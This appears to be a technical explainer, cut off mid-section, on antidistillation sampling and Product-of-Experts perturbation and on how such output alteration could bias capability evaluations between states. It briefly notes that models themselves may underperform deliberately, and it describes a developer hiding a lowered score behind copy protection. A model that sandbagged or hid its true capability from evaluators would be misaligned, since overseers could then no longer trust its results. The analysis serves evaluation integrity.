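# Altering a model's outputs to hinder distillation, and what this does to capability evaluations

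## Why a tested model's outputs might be altered

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires the teacher's abilities. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. A competitor can use the same technique to copy much of what a model can do without obtaining its weights, the numbers that make up the model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three rival laboratories of doing this to its Claude models. Some model owners have turned to output perturbation, which means deliberately changing the released text or probabilities so that they remain usable for a reader but are worse as training data.

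Altering a model's outputs might protect it from being copied, but it might also mislead anyone who uses those outputs as evidence of what the model can do. This could happen when one state tests another state's model to find out how capable it is.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program then draws one token at random in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This drawing is sampling, and Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, write the usual rule as

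$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t};\theta)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far, $\theta$ is the model's weights, $p$ is the list of next-token probabilities, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. The temperature, $\tau$, controls how random the draw is. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they flatten to roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token.

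Whoever controls the sampling step can alter a model's outputs without changing its weights. Savani and colleagues propose doing this with antidistillation sampling (ADS), which shifts each choice towards tokens that are likely to make a student model trained on them perform worse.

### Distillation and reasoning traces

Language models are usually distilled by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new examples. The distiller collects prompts, gets the teacher to answer them, and trains the student on the resulting pairs (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, 2026). If the owner also releases the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn more from each token, because the probabilities show how the teacher ranked the alternatives. But text alone is enough. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*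 (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned a family of small models on about 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model. In the company's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a student with 32 billion parameters did better on every benchmark than a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success.

Models such as R1 write out a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. A trace teaches a student model more than an answer does because, as Libon and colleagues put it, the student also learns how to break the problem down. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of this in *Scale or Reason?*. They gave one teacher the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and then off, and trained separate students on the two sets of outputs. On open-ended mathematics, a student with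 7 billion parameters scored 66.3 after training on traces and 45.0 after training on ordinary answers. The traces were 5 to 20 times longer, so training on them took far more compute. When Boizard and colleagues held training compute equal, a larger student trained on ordinary answers generally did at least as well. A state copying a rival's model would probably find it harder to obtain outputs than to pay for training, so the comparison at a fixed set of prompts is more relevant here.

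Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, removed all the working from a teacher model's responses. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, a student model scored 67.8% after training on the full responses and 31.4% after training on the bare answers. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because removing the working also cut the score of the teacher's own outputs from 78.4% to 12.6%, which suggests that many correct answers were removed too. On programming tasks, removing the working did not lower the student's score (93.9% against 91.5%), which Jiang explains by saying that code already contains the reasoning that solves the problem.

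Training on traces does not always improve a model more than training on answers alone. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages. Training on answers alone raised its score from 34.2% to 56.2%, while training on its own unedited traces raised it only to 42.6%. On a different benchmark, training on answers alone lowered the score from 51.6% to 47.9%, while training on traces raised it slightly, to 52.1%. The traces came from the model itself and not from a stronger teacher, so the result bears only indirectly on copying. It does suggest that training on traces adds skill that carries over to new problems, which is what a copier would most want.

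Several commercial providers hide their models' reasoning traces, which makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that final responses alone were poorer training data than responses with reasoning, but still revealed enough about how the teacher works for a distiller to exploit.

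### One state tests another's model

States may have good reason to test each other's AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that such tests could show that capabilities are advancing slowly, and so reduce the pressure to race. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which the parties to an agreement can assess each other's compliance. It calls the state trying to demonstrate its compliance the Prover and the state checking it the Verifier. A verification evaluation is a test that serves this purpose by establishing for another party what a model can do.

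Suppose that states A and B have agreed that neither will deploy a model above a certain level of skill at, say, cyberattack, and B has a set of tasks for testing A's model. A will not hand over the weights, because B could then run the model. B also refuses to share its tasks, because A could train the model to do badly on them and because they may reveal what B knows about cyberattack. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security trade-off, in which the openness that would prove compliance also appears to make a state less secure.

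An enclave, a hardware-isolated computing environment that can prove to outsiders which program it is running, offers a way round it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a private signing key. Each time the enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so that even the owner of the building cannot read the contents. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, and signs the collected hashes. A and B send in the weights and the tasks only after each has checked these hashes against those of the software they have approved. This proof, called attestation, can also cover the results. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that it can let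 a third party confirm that a particular output came from a particular model, which would stop A from quietly substituting a weaker one.

Organisations have already run evaluations inside enclaves. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic ran one in under two hours. The model (GPT-2, an old one) and the biology questions were both public, so there were no secrets to protect. Trask and colleagues later used an enclave to protect real secrets on both sides, running Google DeepMind's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark.

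That pilot depended on more goodwill than two rival states are likely to have. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips would withstand a well-resourced state attacker, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates enclaves on AI chips as still needing research and development before they could be used for a treaty. Even with a perfect enclave, A and B would still disagree about its outputs.

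### What leaves the enclave

B needs to receive at least a verdict on whether the model is above or below the agreed limit, which is one bit of information. Trask and colleagues illustrate this kind of release with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. A program in an enclave takes both figures, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. A score carries a little more information, but on a test of 500 pass-or-fail tasks it can take only 501 values, or less than nine bits. A student model cannot learn by imitating a verdict or a score, so neither is of any real use for distillation unless B is allowed to run so many small tests that the scores begin to reveal individual answers.

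A student model would learn a little from a list of the tested model's multiple-choice answers. When the task is to write a program or a plan, the answer is the work itself, and Jiang's results on code suggest that a student could learn from it almost as well as from the full response. Full transcripts with reasoning traces would help B the most.

Proposals for enclave testing tend to give the evaluator little detail. In *TRUCE* (2024), the enclave decrypts the model and the benchmark, runs the test and releases only the results. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) would publish attested results to a public registry. Trask and colleagues also designed their framework to send the evaluator aggregate metrics, but in their pilot the evaluator's staff decrypted the model's outputs and graded them. Evaluators who have to judge free text have reason to want to see it.

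One evaluation of a few thousand tasks is small compared with DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, and B could hardly reproduce a leading model from it. But Jiang's students trained on 10,000 prompts, and Shen and colleagues raised a small student's score on grade-school mathematics from 27% to 52% with 1,250 examples built from a teacher's final responses. Part of that gain must have come from learning to answer in the expected form, since the same student had started at 0.2% on a multiple-choice test, far below guessing. Still, the risk seems real for a narrow skill, or if an agreement provides for repeated testing. B also writes the tasks, and could choose them for their value as training prompts.

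### The reader and the copier are the same party

Most of a commercial provider's customers only want to use its model, and a few want to copy it. The provider can watch for suspicious traffic, close accounts, and hope for countermeasures that weaken outputs as training data "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers", as Anthropic describes its aim. Research on output perturbation has largely treated legitimate users and attackers as separate groups too. But B is both the legitimate reader of A's outputs and a possible distiller, so A cannot serve one while hindering the other. Jiang observes that any output useful to a legitimate user is also useful for distillation.

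The conflict predates today's language models. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) considers a buyer who tests a seller's AI model before paying for it. The buyer might copy the model, or rig the test so that the model scores low and its price falls.

The incentives differ when the parties are states. A wants B to copy as little as possible. Under an agreement that limits capabilities, A may also gain from a low measured score. Scher and Thiergart list deliberate underperformance, by developers or by models themselves, among the unsolved problems of evaluation. If A perturbed its model's outputs, it could blame a poor result on the protection against copying. B wants the true score but may also gain from detailed outputs that help it copy the model, and it can say that it needs the transcripts to check the grading. Each side can therefore give a legitimate reason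 for a request that would also help it cheat.

Attestation does not fully rule out altered outputs. Trask and colleagues let a model's owner redact parts of its code if the redacted parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave. This restriction protects B's tasks, but it would not prevent A from altering outputs, because shifting next-token probabilities is ordinary arithmetic that needs no outside connection.

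### Two meanings of a valid evaluation

Scher and Thiergart say that an evaluation between states must test the right model, protect both sides' secrets, and measure what it is meant to measure. Altering the model's outputs helps protect secrets but may distort the measurement, in two ways that are easy to confuse.

The clean score is a model's result on unaltered outputs, and the perturbed score is its result on altered ones. The score shift is the perturbed score minus the clean score, and an evaluation is valid in one sense if this shift is zero on average. If A's model solves 72% of the tasks with clean outputs and 66% with altered ones, the shift is minus 6 points, and the model appears to be below an agreed ceiling of 70% when it is actually above it. B could correct for a shift of known size, but not for one that only A can measure.

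An evaluation is valid in the second sense if its transcripts can support an audit. B, or a neutral inspector, may want to read them to check whether the grader marked them fairly and whether the model was really trying. An enclave that grades clean outputs and releases only a number can produce an unbiased score, but it leaves nothing to audit. A perturbation might leave every final answer correct and the score unchanged but fill the traces with steps that the model would not ordinarily have written.

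Whether A should be allowed to alter its outputs, and whether B should accept them, depends on evidence about two questions: does altering the outputs stop a distiller who adapts to it, and does it change what the evaluation measures?

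## How the perturbation is computed: theory

Antidistillation sampling (ADS) depends on an estimate of how much worse a student would become if trained on each possible next token. The defender (the teacher's owner) cannot measure this directly because it doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so Savani and colleagues use a proxy student as a stand-in. In their main experiments, the teacher had 7 billion parameters and the proxy 3 billion. Below, $\theta_T$ denotes the teacher's weights and $\theta_P$ the proxy's.

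### The harm done by one token

The defender begins by choosing a downstream loss, $\ell(\theta_P)$, a number that rises as the proxy gets worse at the task the defender wants to protect. Savani and colleagues set aside 30% of their training problems, had the teacher write out solutions, and computed the loss from the probabilities the proxy gave to the tokens in those solutions. Each token adds the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. This loss measures how closely the proxy imitates the teacher's working on one kind of problem, which is related to how many problems the proxy can solve but not the same.

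Suppose the teacher has written the text $x_{1:t}$ and might write the token $x_{t+1}$ next. A student that trains on this token adjusts its weights to make the token more likely after that text. It does so by following a gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each weight changes. One training step moves the proxy's weights to

$$\theta_P^{+} = \theta_P + \eta\,s(x_{t+1})$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and $s(x_{t+1})$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability, written $\nabla\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)$. The harm done by the token is the resulting change in the loss:

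$$\Delta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) = \ell(\theta_P^{+}) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that training on the token makes the proxy worse at the protected task, and a negative $\Delta$ means that it makes the proxy better. The defender wants the teacher to favour tokens that have a high $\Delta$ but are still plausible outputs for the teacher.

Calculating $\Delta$ directly would be far too slow. To choose a single token, the defender would have to compute a gradient, update the proxy and run it over the whole held-out set for every token in the vocabulary. Language models often have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens.

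### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

Savani and colleagues avoid this cost in two moves. They first treat the training step as infinitely small. Dividing $\Delta$ by $\eta$ rescales every token's score equally, so the defender can make up for it by adjusting the perturbation strength. As $\eta$ shrinks to zero, the ratio approaches

$$\big\langle \nabla\ell(\theta_P),\ s(x_{t+1})\big\rangle$$

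The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The inner product is positive when training on the token pushes the weights in a direction that raises the loss. The gradient of the loss is the same for every token, so the defender can compute it once and store it as $g$, but the other gradient differs from token to token.

The second move relies on the fact that an inner product has the same value in either order. The number above is the rate at which the loss rises when the proxy trains on the token. It is also the rate at which the token's log-probability rises when the proxy's weights move in the direction $g$, towards a higher loss. The defender can measure this second rate for all tokens at once, because a single run of a language model (a forward pass) gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary. It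 makes two copies of the proxy, shifts the weights of one by a small amount $h$ along $g$ and those of the other by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compares their outputs:

$$\hat\Delta(\cdot\mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P + h g) - \log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P - h g)}{2h}$$

The copy at $\theta_P + hg$ is a slightly worse student than the original, and the copy at $\theta_P - hg$ is a slightly better one. A token scores highly if the worse copy gives it a higher probability than the better copy does. Savani and colleagues call $\hat\Delta$ a penalty, but it penalizes the student, so a positive value makes the teacher more likely to write the token.

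An earlier form of the method compared one shifted copy with the original proxy. The later form uses a central difference, which shifts the weights in both directions and cancels the largest error. For example, suppose a token's log-probability is −1.200 under the original proxy, −1.166 under the worse copy and −1.226 under the better one, with $h = 0.01$. The one-sided estimate is 0.034 / 0.01 = 3.4. The central estimate is 0.060 / 0.02 = 3.0, which is the true slope if the log-probability follows a parabola through these three points. Both forms take two forward passes, so the more accurate estimate needs no extra compute.

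If the defender sets $h$ too large, the curve bends too much between the two copies for the estimate to be accurate. If $h$ is too small, rounding error hides the difference, because language models usually store each weight to only two or three significant digits. Savani and colleagues checked the estimate against exact derivatives and settled on $h = 0.01$. They did not use exact derivatives throughout because the software for these did not support the fast attention routines that language models normally use, which made sampling about eight times slower. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) adapts the method to image classifiers and chooses $h$ in the same way, by minimising the gap between the estimate and the exact value. At the best setting, the two had almost exactly the same magnitude.

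### The adjusted sampling rule

ADS adds the penalty to the teacher's log-probabilities before drawing a token:

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_T)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})\right)$$

The perturbation strength, $\lambda$, sets how much weight the penalty gets, and at $\lambda = 0$ the rule reduces to ordinary sampling. The complete procedure is:

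1. Before any sampling, compute the gradient $g$ of the downstream loss and save the two shifted copies of the proxy.
2. For each new token, run the teacher once and each copy once on the text so far.
3. Compute $\hat\Delta$ for the whole vocabulary from the two copies' outputs.
4. Add $\lambda\hat\Delta$ to the teacher's log-probabilities, draw a token, append it and go back to step 2.

Running a proxy about half the teacher's size twice per token roughly doubles the computation. Zico Kolter, who developed ADS with Savani and colleagues, said in an April 2025 talk that the method was not yet practical, and mentioned the extra passes and the loss of accuracy in the teacher's outputs.

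A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show what the rule does. Suppose that the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, that their penalties are −1, +1 and +2, and that $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$. Adding to a logarithm is the same as multiplying the probability, so each probability gets multiplied by $e^{\lambda\hat\Delta}$:

| Token | Teacher's probability | Penalty | Multiplier | Product | After rescaling |
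|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | −1 | 0.607 | 0.425 | 0.44 |
| Second | 0.25 | +1 | 1.649 | 0.412 | 0.42 |
| Third | 0.05 | +2 | 2.718 | 0.136 | 0.14 |

The probability of the first token, the one a student would benefit from, falls from 0.70 to 0.44. The third token becomes almost three times as likely but remains uncommon, because the teacher initially assigned it so little probability.

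The first token is still narrowly the most likely. Ullah and Khojasteh show that the second token overtakes it when the perturbation strength $\lambda$, multiplied by the gap between the two tokens' penalties, exceeds the gap between their log-probabilities. Here the log-probabilities differ by $\log(0.70/0.25) \approx 1.03$ and the penalties by 2, so the top choice flips at $\lambda \approx 0.51$. If the teacher had been more confident, giving the first token a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.01, the flip would come at about 2.3 with the same penalties. The same $\lambda$ can therefore leave most of a trace almost unchanged and overturn the few choices where the teacher's top probabilities were close.

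A student that sees only text gets one token drawn from the altered probabilities at each position. Ullah and Khojasteh point out that the tilt reaches such a student only on average, over many tokens, whereas a student that sees the released probabilities gets the full tilt at every token. The same is true of an evaluator, since one drawn token gives almost no evidence of whether its probability was 0.25 or 0.42.

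The value of $\lambda$ alone does not determine how strong a perturbation is, because the size of $\hat\Delta$ also depends on the length of $g$, which varies with the proxy and the definition of the loss. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) ran ADS at $\lambda = 0.052$ on grade-school mathematics problems, and the teacher's accuracy fell from 87% to 82%. When they used a smaller proxy from the same family at the same $\lambda$, accuracy fell to 21%, and they had to lower $\lambda$ to 0.027 to restore it. If state B were testing state A's model, an agreement that only capped $\lambda$ would not protect B, because A could choose a proxy or a loss that made the perturbation far more disruptive at the same $\lambda$.

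### A game between teacher and distiller

Allouah and colleagues build their theory on a more meaningful limit, which restricts how far the released outputs may drift from the originals. Here $y$ now stands for a whole response to a prompt $x$. The reference teacher, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, gives the probability of each response before alteration, and the released teacher, $\pi_{\text{rel}}$, gives the probability afterward. The effective student distribution, $\pi_{\text{eff}}$, is the mix of responses that the distiller trains on after choosing a weight for each one.

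They measure drift by KL divergence, which for two distributions $\pi$ and $\pi'$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi'(y)}$$

It is zero if the two are identical and grows as they separate. In the three-token example, the divergence of the altered probabilities from the originals is 0.16 nats. For whole responses, the divergence adds up from token to token. Each player has a budget:

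$$\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{rel}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{eff}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{rel}}) \le \rho$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over prompts. The fidelity budget $\varepsilon$ keeps the defender from releasing responses that the original model would hardly ever give, and so limits how far a test score can move. The adaptation budget $\rho$ limits how much the distiller can filter or reweight the responses it receives. A passive distiller has $\rho = 0$. If $\rho$ is finite, the distiller cannot train on a response that the teacher could never have released, because the divergence would be infinite.

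The last ingredient is a value function, $v(x,y)$, which says how useful a response is for training the student. The defender moves first and tries to minimise the value that the distiller can extract, and the distiller then maximises it:

$$\inf_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\ \sup_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{eff}}}\,[v(x,y)]$$

Allouah and colleagues prove that each side's best response has a simple form, called an exponential tilt, which multiplies each probability by an exponential and rescales the results:

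$$\pi_{\text{rel}}^{\star}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)} \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{eff}}^{\star}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta v(x,y)}$$

The defender tilts away from valuable responses and the distiller tilts towards them. Each player increases its tilt until it has used up its budget, so the budgets determine $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

The proof is short. Take a single prompt, write $\pi_\lambda$ for the tilted distribution and $Z_\lambda$ for the constant that makes it sum to one, and let $\pi$ be any other release the defender might choose. Substituting the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives

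$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[v] + \frac{1}{\lambda}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\lambda}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\log Z_\lambda$$

The left side is the value given away plus a penalty for diverging from the original. On the right, only the first term depends on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is smallest when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$. Therefore, no other release with the same divergence from the original gives away less value. The distiller's half of the theorem follows from the same argument with the signs reversed.

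ADS corresponds to one choice of value function. Let a response be valuable to the extent that a training step on it lowers the downstream loss:

$$v_{\text{grad}}(x,y) = -\big\langle\nabla\ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(y\mid x;\theta_P)\big\rangle$$

This is the limit Savani and colleagues derived, with a minus sign because what harms the student has negative value to the student. Putting $v_{\text{grad}}$ into the defender's best response multiplies each probability by the exponential of $\lambda$ times the harm, which is the ADS rule. Savani and colleagues introduced this form as a reasonable way to combine two aims, and the theorem shows that it is the best possible form if the value function is right and the distiller is passive.

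The theorem is less reassuring about a distiller who adapts. Substituting the defender's best response into the distiller's gives

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}^{\star}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(\beta-\lambda)v}$$

If $\beta = \lambda$, the two tilts cancel and the distiller trains on the original distribution. In the three-token example, a distiller who multiplies 0.44, 0.42 and 0.14 by $e^{0.5}$, $e^{-0.5}$ and $e^{-1}$ and renormalizes recovers 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. This requires an adaptation budget of 0.15 nats, slightly less than the 0.16 the defender used. A distiller with a larger budget would get better training data than the unaltered teacher provides.

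In practice, the distiller could not cancel the perturbation exactly. It doesn't know the defender's proxy or held-out set, so it can only estimate the value function, for example from its own student's gradients. It also needs several responses to the same prompt to favour the good ones. With one response per prompt, it can only compare responses to different prompts, as Allouah and colleagues' training procedure does within each batch. A state that receives one transcript per test task would have the same limitation.

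Neither half of the theorem solves the whole game, because the defender's formula takes no account of how the distiller will respond. Allouah and colleagues analyse the full game in an appendix and prove that it has an optimal pair of strategies. A defender who expects the distiller to adapt should minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta v(x,y)}\right]$$

instead of the average value. The exponential makes rare but very valuable responses count for more. Compare a release in which every response has a value of 0 with one in which a tenth of the responses have a value of 3 and the rest −1/3. Both average zero, so a passive distiller gains equally from either. With $\beta = 1$ the expression is 0 for the first and 0.98 for the second, because an adaptive distiller can pick out the valuable tenth. ADS treats the two alike, and so does the cheaper method that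 Allouah and colleagues go on to propose.

### Product-of-Experts

Evaluating $v_{\text{grad}}$, even by the finite-difference trick, takes two passes of the proxy per token. Allouah and colleagues suggest a simpler measure of value, the gap between the teacher's log-probability for a response and the proxy's:

$$v_{\text{gap}}(x,y) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{P}(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_P$ is the proxy. A response that the teacher is much more likely to give than the proxy probably reflects something the teacher can do and the proxy cannot, so a student might have most to learn from it. Substituting this into the defender's best response gives

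$$\pi_{\text{rel}}^{\star}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\lambda(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}-\log\pi_P)} = \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\,\pi_P^{\,\lambda}$$

This is a geometric mixture of the teacher and the proxy, and Allouah and colleagues call it Product-of-Experts (PoE). They write $\gamma$ for the proxy's share, to keep it apart from the $\lambda$ of ADS, and apply the mixture one token at a time:

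$$x_{t+1}\sim\frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{(1-\gamma)\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_T)+\gamma\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)}{\tau}\right)$$

This is ordinary sampling from the teacher at $\gamma = 0$ and from the proxy at $\gamma = 1$. In Allouah and colleagues' main comparisons, $\gamma$ was 0.65 or 0.75, so the proxy had more weight than the teacher. An evaluator who received these outputs would be testing a blend of the teacher and a deliberately weaker proxy.

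PoE needs only one pass of the proxy per token and uses no gradients or downstream loss. On grade-school mathematics, PoE took 1.64 times as long as undefended generation, compared with 2.93 times for ADS. On harder competition problems, PoE took 2.33 times as long and ADS took 3.85 times as long.

To apply PoE to the three tokens, suppose the proxy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. These fit the penalties used earlier, because probabilities sum to one, so the exact penalties must average zero under the proxy, and 0.60 × (−1) + 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 0. With $\gamma = 0.5$, each token's new probability is proportional to the square root of the product of the teacher's and proxy's probabilities. The products are 0.42, 0.05 and 0.01, their square roots are 0.648, 0.224 and 0.100, and rescaling gives 0.67, 0.23 and 0.10. The next table compares this with ADS, both at the original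 strength and at a weaker one that gives the same KL divergence as PoE. A higher average penalty means more harm to the student by ADS's measure.

| Release | First token | Second token | Third token | KL divergence from teacher (nats) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered teacher | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.35 |
| ADS, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.16 | +0.27 |
| ADS, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.023 | −0.12 |
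| PoE, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.023 | −0.23 |

ADS makes the second token more likely, because training on it would harm the proxy, while PoE makes it slightly less likely, because the teacher already gives it a higher probability than the proxy does. At the same divergence, ADS raises the average penalty more than PoE does, as the theorem guarantees. PoE does better by $v_{\text{gap}}$, cutting the average gap from 0.09 to 0.01, while ADS cuts it only to 0.06. Each method is optimal by its own definition of value, but the theorem doesn't establish which definition better predicts what a real student learns, so this has to be determined from measured student accuracies.

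The formulas also suggest that the two methods will damage text differently. ADS multiplies the teacher's probability for a token by a power of the ratio of the worse copy's probability to the better copy's. That ratio can be large even for an absurd token, because both copies give it a tiny probability and the worse copy's need only be higher by a small absolute amount. The teacher's low probability makes such tokens unlikely to be sampled, but at a high $\lambda$ some will be. PoE multiplies the teacher's probability by the proxy's, which is tiny for an absurd token. Allouah and colleagues therefore expected PoE's traces to be more readable.

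### What the theory assumes

The derivation of ADS predicts the effect of one infinitely small training step on the proxy as it stands before training. Real distillers take many larger steps. Savani and colleagues trained their students for four passes over about 5,200 problems in batches of 32, or roughly 650 steps. Because the effects of small steps add up, the prediction should hold early in training, but the gradient $g$ that the defender computed at the start describes the student less accurately as the weights change. The theory also doesn't account for training after distillation, such as the further reinforcement learning that Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, consider a realistic part of an attack.

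The defender must also hope that whatever harms the proxy will harm the real student. In their slides, Savani and colleagues attribute this transfer to "cross-arch. similarity", the idea that models of different designs learn in similar ways. They have some evidence of transfer. When they trained a Llama-family student on traces made with a Qwen proxy, its loss fell on those traces but rose on the held-out problems, as intended. But there is no theorem establishing how similar the two models must be. If state B were copying state A's model, it would presumably train the strongest student it had, and A would know little about that student. Both ADS and PoE also combine the teacher's and the proxy's scores token by token, so A's proxy must share the teacher's vocabulary, while B's student need not.

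ADS protects only the ability that the downstream loss measures. A gradient computed on mathematics problems identifies the tokens that would make the proxy worse at mathematics, but training on those tokens might not affect its programming, or might even improve it. In a verification evaluation, A would know the general subject of the test, such as cyberattack, and could write its own held-out tasks, but it could not be sure that B wanted the transcripts to distill that ability. PoE avoids this problem because it has no downstream loss, but it relies on the assumption that a gap in probability marks something worth learning, and some gaps will only reflect a difference in style.

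The loss doesn't have to measure an ability. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, by Xu, Robey and colleagues, uses the same derivation to leave a detectable mark on students. For each context, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the aim is to increase the probability, $q$, that the student's next token will be green. Differentiating $q$ with respect to the proxy's output scores gives a penalty of $p(1-q)$ for a green token and $-pq$ for a red one, where $p$ is the proxy's probability for that token. Computing this penalty takes only one proxy pass. The teacher then favours green tokens, most strongly those to which the proxy already assigns a high probability, and a student trained on its text learns to favour them too. This would not stop B from copying A's model, but A might be able to prove the copying later.

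ADS and PoE also apply the tilt to one token at a time. The theorem applies it to complete responses, but there are too many possible responses to list and rescale. Rescaling token by token ignores what each token leads to. Suppose that the teacher is equally likely to begin with either of two words, each with a penalty of zero. After the first word, every continuation has a penalty of zero. After the second, half of the continuations have a penalty of 2 and the rest have a penalty of zero. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the teacher would begin with the second word 65% of the time under the tilt over complete responses, because that word can lead to text that is more harmful to a student. The token-level rule leaves the probability at 50%, because the two words have equal penalties. For the same reason, it does not make the teacher less likely to choose a word that leads to text a student would learn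 much from.

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, describe ADS as a greedy method, one that makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead. They propose a more general version of the game, in which the defender chooses a whole set of training data, $D$, and the distiller then chooses any training procedure, $T$, from a set $\mathcal{F}$:

$$\max_{D\in\mathcal{S}}\ \inf_{T\in\mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(T(D);x)\big]$$

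Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the trained student's loss on new data, so the defender wants it to stay high even under the best procedure available to the distiller. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the data the defender is willing to release, and can exclude text that a filter would recognise as altered. In this framework, ADS is the special case in which $\mathcal{F}$ contains only ordinary training on the data as received. Libon and colleagues likewise observe that nearly all tests of such defences assumed a distiller who queries each prompt once and trains on the results without filtering them. Hartman and colleagues' version is closer to what a determined state could do, since $\mathcal{F}$ can include filtering, rewriting and later training. It has no known formula for the best defence, but the narrower game of Allouah and colleagues has one because the distiller can only reweight.

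## How far a score can move: theory

Allouah and colleagues measure the fidelity budget $\varepsilon$ in their game in nats, but an evaluator needs to know how many points a test score can move within that budget. Standard results from information theory provide the conversion and show that a drift too small to notice in any single response can still change a score substantially.

### From nats to points

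For a task $x$, let $C_x$ be the set of responses that the grader would mark as correct. The model's chance of passing is the total probability of that set, and its expected score is the average chance over all tasks:

$$s_{\text{ref}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(C_x\mid x) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{rel}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\pi_{\text{rel}}(C_x\mid x)$$

The score shift is $s_{\text{rel}} - s_{\text{ref}}$. A perturbation changes the score only by moving probability into or out of $C_x$. The most it can move into or out of any set of responses is the total variation distance:

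$$d_{\text{TV}} = \max_A\,\big|\pi_{\text{rel}}(A\mid x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)\big| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y\big|\pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big|$$

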